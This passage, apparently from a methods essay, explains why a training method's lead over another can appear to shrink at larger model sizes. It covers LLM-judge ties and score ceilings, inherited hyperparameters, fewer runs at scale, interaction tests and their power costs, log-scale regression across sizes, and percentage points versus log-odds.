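There is good evidence that judges struggle with close pairs. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs, which classified answers with 96.5% accuracy on average. Any two judge models differed in accuracy by 1.2 points on average, but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges declared more ties as two search passages became closer in quality, but were usually right when they picked a winner. Close pairs of chat answers may be even harder to judge, because chat answers are more complex than search passages.

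A second problem is that scores bunch near the top of the scale when each answer is scored separately. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers that people had rejected. If ordinary answers already score 8, a stronger model's answers have little room to differ in score.

Frequent ties at 7B don't prove that the judge is at fault, because the two answers may be equally good. Researchers can test the judge on pairs with a known ranking. They could take answers from the models at each size, insert one factual error into a copy of each answer, and count how often the judge prefers the original. If it prefers the original less often for the larger models' answers, some of the shrinkage probably comes from the judge. A stronger judge or human raters should then find a larger gap on the same outputs.

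A gap that seems large can also become doubtful when a second judge compares the same policies. Raychev and colleagues found leads of 135 and 269 Elo points for two pairs of 4B policies, which correspond to win rates of about 68% and 82% on the usual Elo scale. They then had a different and much larger judge compare 40 answers from each pair. The supposedly better policy won 17 of 40 (42.5%) in the first pair and 25 of 40 (62.5%) in the second. The standard error with 40 prompts is about 8 percentage points, so the small sample alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The two judges may score stories by different criteria.

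### Settings carried over from another size

Teams often tune a new method on small models, where tuning takes less compute, and keep the settings for a few large runs. The new method's lead at 1B then comes partly from good settings, and some of that benefit may be lost at 7B. If the settings happen to suit the larger model better, the gap can widen instead. In either case, the trend should change when researchers retune both methods at each size.

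Training settings can easily have a larger effect than the choice of method. Raychev and colleagues used β = 0.02 and one learning rate for every policy size in their main comparison. In a separate experiment with a 4B policy, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1122. This experiment used fewer training prompts and a separate set of ratings, so its ratings aren't exactly comparable with those in the main comparison, but the increase is more than twice the largest gap between the two kinds of judge. They varied β at only one policy size, so it is unclear how much of the widening gap would remain if each size had a suitable β. The same doubt applies to the results of Hou and colleagues, who used one training strategy from 9B to 200B.

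A full learning-rate search at the larger size usually takes too much compute, but a small one can reveal the problem. Researchers can train each method at 7B with the inherited learning rate, half of it and double it. If a method scores clearly better at half or double the rate, its original score was below what it can reach at 7B. Comparing two methods this way takes six runs and gives both the same number of chances to benefit from a lucky seed.

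### Fewer runs at the larger size

Loss of precision is probably one of the most common explanations, because large runs cost more and teams do fewer of them. In a hypothetical example, a team trains each method five times at 1B and twice at 7B. At both sizes, the observed gap is 3 points and the SD between runs is 1.5 points for each method.

| | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 5 | 2 |
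| Mean of A | 53 | 73 |
| Mean of B | 50 | 70 |
| SE of the gap | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.8 to 5.2 | −3.5 to 9.5 |
| p-value | 0.013 | 0.18 |

An advantage can lose statistical significance in a larger model simply because there are fewer runs, which makes the confidence interval wider. A paper might then report that method A is significantly better at 1B but that its advantage disappears at 7B, even though the estimated gap is the same at both sizes.

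When a study has fewer runs at 7B than at 1B, a gap can be significant only at 1B even if it is the same at both sizes. If the true gap were 3 points and the true SD 1.5 points at both sizes, a t-test would detect the gap about 79% of the time with five runs per method at 1B and about 22% of the time with two runs per method at 7B. Roughly six in ten such studies would find a significant gap at 1B but not at 7B.

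### Testing whether the gap changed

If a gap between methods is significant at one model size but not at another, that isn't evidence that the gap differs between the two sizes. Gelman and Stern (2006) make this point about statistical comparisons in general in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Gelman's 2005 blog post, *the difference*, gives an example in which one experiment finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant, and another finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which isn't. The difference between the effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the difference is barely larger than its standard error.

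Very different p-values can be compatible with equal effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 from two identical experiments. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.53. Because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large. The difference is therefore only 1.08 of its own standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

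The mistake is common in other fields. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 articles with titles describing an effect that differed between the sexes. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference in effect. Only 48 articles provided suitable statistical evidence for the claim.

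The correct test estimates the interaction, which is the change in the gap, and its standard error:

SE(change) = √( SE(gap at 7B)² + SE(gap at 1B)² )

In the invented example, the estimated change in the gap from 1B to 7B is 0 points, with a standard error of √(1.50² + 0.95²) = 1.77 points. If all four groups of runs share one SD, there are ten degrees of freedom and the 95% interval runs from −4.0 to 4.0 points. The gap at 7B could therefore be zero or more than twice the gap at 1B, so the data don't show whether the advantage disappears or persists.

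Even unlimited 1B runs can't fix this, because the 7B runs alone give the change a standard error of 1.5 points. Adding one 7B run per method would reduce the standard error to about 1.55 points, which is nearly as low.

In Raychev and colleagues' results, the immediate judge's lead rose by 337 Elo points between the 0.6B and 8B policies. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 47 and 106 for the two leads, so by the same rough calculation, the increase is about 2.9 times its standard error. Those intervals come from resampling the evaluator's comparisons and don't include variation between training runs. The trend is therefore well supported for these trained policies, but it could look different after retraining.

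### What the test costs

If the gap between methods changes from one model size to another by as much as the original gap, detecting that change takes twice as many runs per method at each size as detecting the original gap, and four times as many in total. If the change is r times as large as the gap, these multiples become 2/r² and 4/r².

| Change in the gap | Runs per method and size, relative to a single gap | Total runs, relative to a single gap |
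|---|---|---|
| Reverses to an equal deficit | 0.5 times | 1 time |
| Disappears | 2 times | 4 times |
| Falls by 70% | 4 times | 8 times |
| Falls by half | 8 times | 16 times |
| Falls by a quarter | 32 times | 64 times |

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the same factors of two and four for psychology experiments. It also calculates that a study with 80% power to detect an effect has only 51% power to detect its disappearance with the same number of participants per group.

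*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the factor of 16. The main effect is the gap averaged over both groups, and its standard error is half that of the interaction. An interaction half as large as the main effect is therefore a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so matching the main effect's relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as much data. Without that extra data, a study with 80% power for the main effect has about 10% power for the interaction, and interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. So if a study is only just large enough to detect a gap between two methods, any statistically significant trend with model size is likely to be exaggerated.

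Six runs per method, or 12 in total, are enough to detect a gap of two SDs at one model size. Showing that the gap has disappeared at a larger size takes about nine runs per method at each size, or 36 in total. Showing that it has halved takes about 32 runs per method at each size, or 128 in total, and half of those are runs of the larger model. Few laboratories could afford 64 runs at 70B, so most claims that a gap shrinks gradually between two sizes will have to remain tentative.

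### Using more than two sizes

If a study covers several sizes, a regression can use all of them at once. With one row of data per training run, the model is:

score = a + b · M + c · L + e · M · L + run error

M is 1 for method A and 0 for method B, and L is log₁₀ of the model's size in billions of parameters. Size is on a log scale because going from 1B to 2B is a much bigger change than going from 70B to 71B. L is zero at 1B, so b is the gap at 1B, and e is the change in the gap for each tenfold increase in size. The confidence interval for e shows how well the data support a trend.

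The meaning of b depends on the model size at which L is zero. If researchers instead define L as the logarithm of the raw parameter count, L is zero for a model with one parameter, and b is the predicted gap at that unrealistic size. The estimate of e stays the same.

With n runs per method at each size and a shared SD:

SE(e) = SD · √(2/n) / √( Σ(L − L̄)² )

The sum runs over the model sizes, so a wider range of sizes gives a more precise estimate of the trend. Adding a size halfway between the others on the log scale lets researchers check whether a straight line fits, though it doesn't make the slope estimate more precise. For example, a line fitted to Li's four gaps between DPO and SimPO falls by 8.2 points per tenfold increase in size, but the gap grew between 0.5B and 1.5B, and most of the fall came between 3B and 7B. Something other than a smooth effect of size, such as the switch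 to adapters, may be responsible.

The regression can also overstate certainty about the effect of model size in general. The gap at 7B may lie off the line because of something peculiar to that pretrained model, and more runs from the same starting model won't average this out. Repeating the comparison with another model family would help more.

### Percentage points or log-odds

A gap between methods can shrink in larger models when measured in percentage points but not when measured in log-odds. If two methods score 55% and 50% with a small model and 91.7% and 90% with a large one, the gap falls from 5 percentage points to 1.7 but stays at about 0.2 in log-odds. The two measures can even show opposite trends. If the large-model scores are 92% and 90%, the gap falls from 5 points to 2 but rises from 0.20 to 0.25 in log-odds. Data Colada has warned about this reversal of signs, citing a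 well-known economics paper.

Log-odds are better for judging whether a method has become less effective, because they largely remove the influence of the ceiling. Researchers can use them in the regression by converting each run's accuracy to log-odds before fitting. Percentage points are better for deciding whether the method is worth its cost, since a developer cares how many more questions the model will answer correctly. At 95% accuracy, a method can keep its full effect in log-odds and still improve accuracy too little to justify a much more expensive training run.

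Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and they exaggerate small differences near those limits. They also don't help when a score measures the wrong thing, as with Li's strict scores at 3B, which largely reflect answer format.

If method A has higher accuracy at 1B and method B has higher accuracy at 7B, the ranking also reverses in log-odds. But whether the gap shrinks can depend on the choice between accuracy and log-odds, and researchers who see both versions of the results may be tempted to pick the one with the clearer trend. They can avoid this by choosing the measure for the main test before they train the larger models.
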